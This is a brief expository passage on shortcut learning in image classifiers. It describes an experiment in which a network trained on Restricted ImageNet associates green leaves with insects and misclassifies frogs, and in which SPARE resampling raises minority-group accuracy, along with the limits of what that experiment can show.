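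Restricted ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes, provides the best evidence that early reliance on a cue also occurs in data not designed to produce it. Yang and colleagues trained a network on it from random starting weights and examined its outputs after eight epochs. The network had learned to associate green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. It still relied on the leaves at the end of training. Resampling with SPARE raised accuracy on the minority of frog pictures from 80.8% to 92.3%. The experiment cannot show whether the leaves delayed the network in learning what an insect looks like, because it had no comparison in which leaves were equally common in every class.
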